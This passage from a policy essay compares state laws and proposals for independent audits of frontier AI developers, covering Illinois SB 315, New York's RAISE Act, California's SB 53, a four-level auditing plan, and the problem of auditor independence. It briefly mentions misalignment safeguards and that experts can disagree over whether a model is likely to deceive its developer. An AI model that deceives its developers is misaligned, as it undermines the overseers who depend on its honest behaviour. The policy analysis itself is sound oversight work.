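Governments can require outside assessments instead of leaving the choice to companies, but most have hesitated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside assessments and then removed them. Developers in those states only have to disclose whether they used an outside assessor. Illinois kept the requirement in its frontier AI law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

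In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such an audit would have had an outsider review OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework. The auditor would have had to decide whether a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require safeguards against misalignment. But if the framework had promised only "appropriate" measures, the auditor might have found nothing to object to. An audit against a company's own policy can settle what the policy means, but it cannot strengthen weak promises unless the auditor may also judge whether the policy is adequate.

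A careless audit might miss violations. The New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at companies where New York City's reviewers had found one.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The government will learn sooner about the incidents that companies report, and companies will have less time to prepare a legal argument for not reporting. But, as under SB 53, the developer would still decide first whether an event counts as an incident.

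The state has also opened registration for large frontier developers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. This should help officials check how companies classify themselves, because they can compare the register with the small number of companies known to train such models. If one were missing, they would have a specific company to question, which officials never had under New York City's hiring law.

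In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published advice on how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the policy should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

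The first two choices are about what the law means, and so far companies have made many of those decisions themselves. Clear guidance on how much detail the law requires could make it harder for a developer to satisfy SB 53 with a few general promises, but guidance alone would not show whether the developer kept its promises. Singer and colleagues also want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

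### Who pays, and who is qualified

The most detailed plan for outside checks comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. The plan has four levels of assurance:

- At **level 1**, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them.
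- At **level 2**, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Parts of this plan would let auditors check how a company interprets the rules. Auditors could choose their own tests and criteria instead of approving the company's choices. They would also judge the company against regulations and industry best practice, so they could criticize a weak safety policy even if the company had followed it perfectly. At present, developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results become public.

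Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience supports that priority, because the state's existing rules on rotation and certification did not produce honest reports while plants hired and paid the auditors.

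Some of the people who wrote the plan work at organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could benefit if audits became compulsory. They also have direct experience of what companies let assessors see.

Copying the Gujarat reform would be difficult with so few qualified AI auditors. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the trial's first year, and more volunteered than the new system needed. If only three organizations could audit a frontier developer, random assignment would still give the company a one-in-three chance of getting its favorite. Brundage and colleagues name expanding this workforce quickly without losing quality as one of the most urgent challenges. Repeat checks would also be harder than having a second engineer measure the same chimney with the same equipment, because two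 experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

The people who write the proposals also move between the companies and the public bodies that supervise them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. An adviser to the project, who also co-wrote the auditing plan, now works at OpenAI. Such moves can give a regulator badly needed expertise, but they make its independence harder to protect. Long waiting periods between jobs would help protect independence but worsen the shortage of auditors, at least at first.

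Developers could still pay for audits, as Gujarat's plants do, if someone else chose the auditor and set the fee. But independent payment would not be enough for reviewers who depend on a company's permission to see its models and records. They would also need a legal right to that access, so that the company could not shut them out of the next review because of a critical report.
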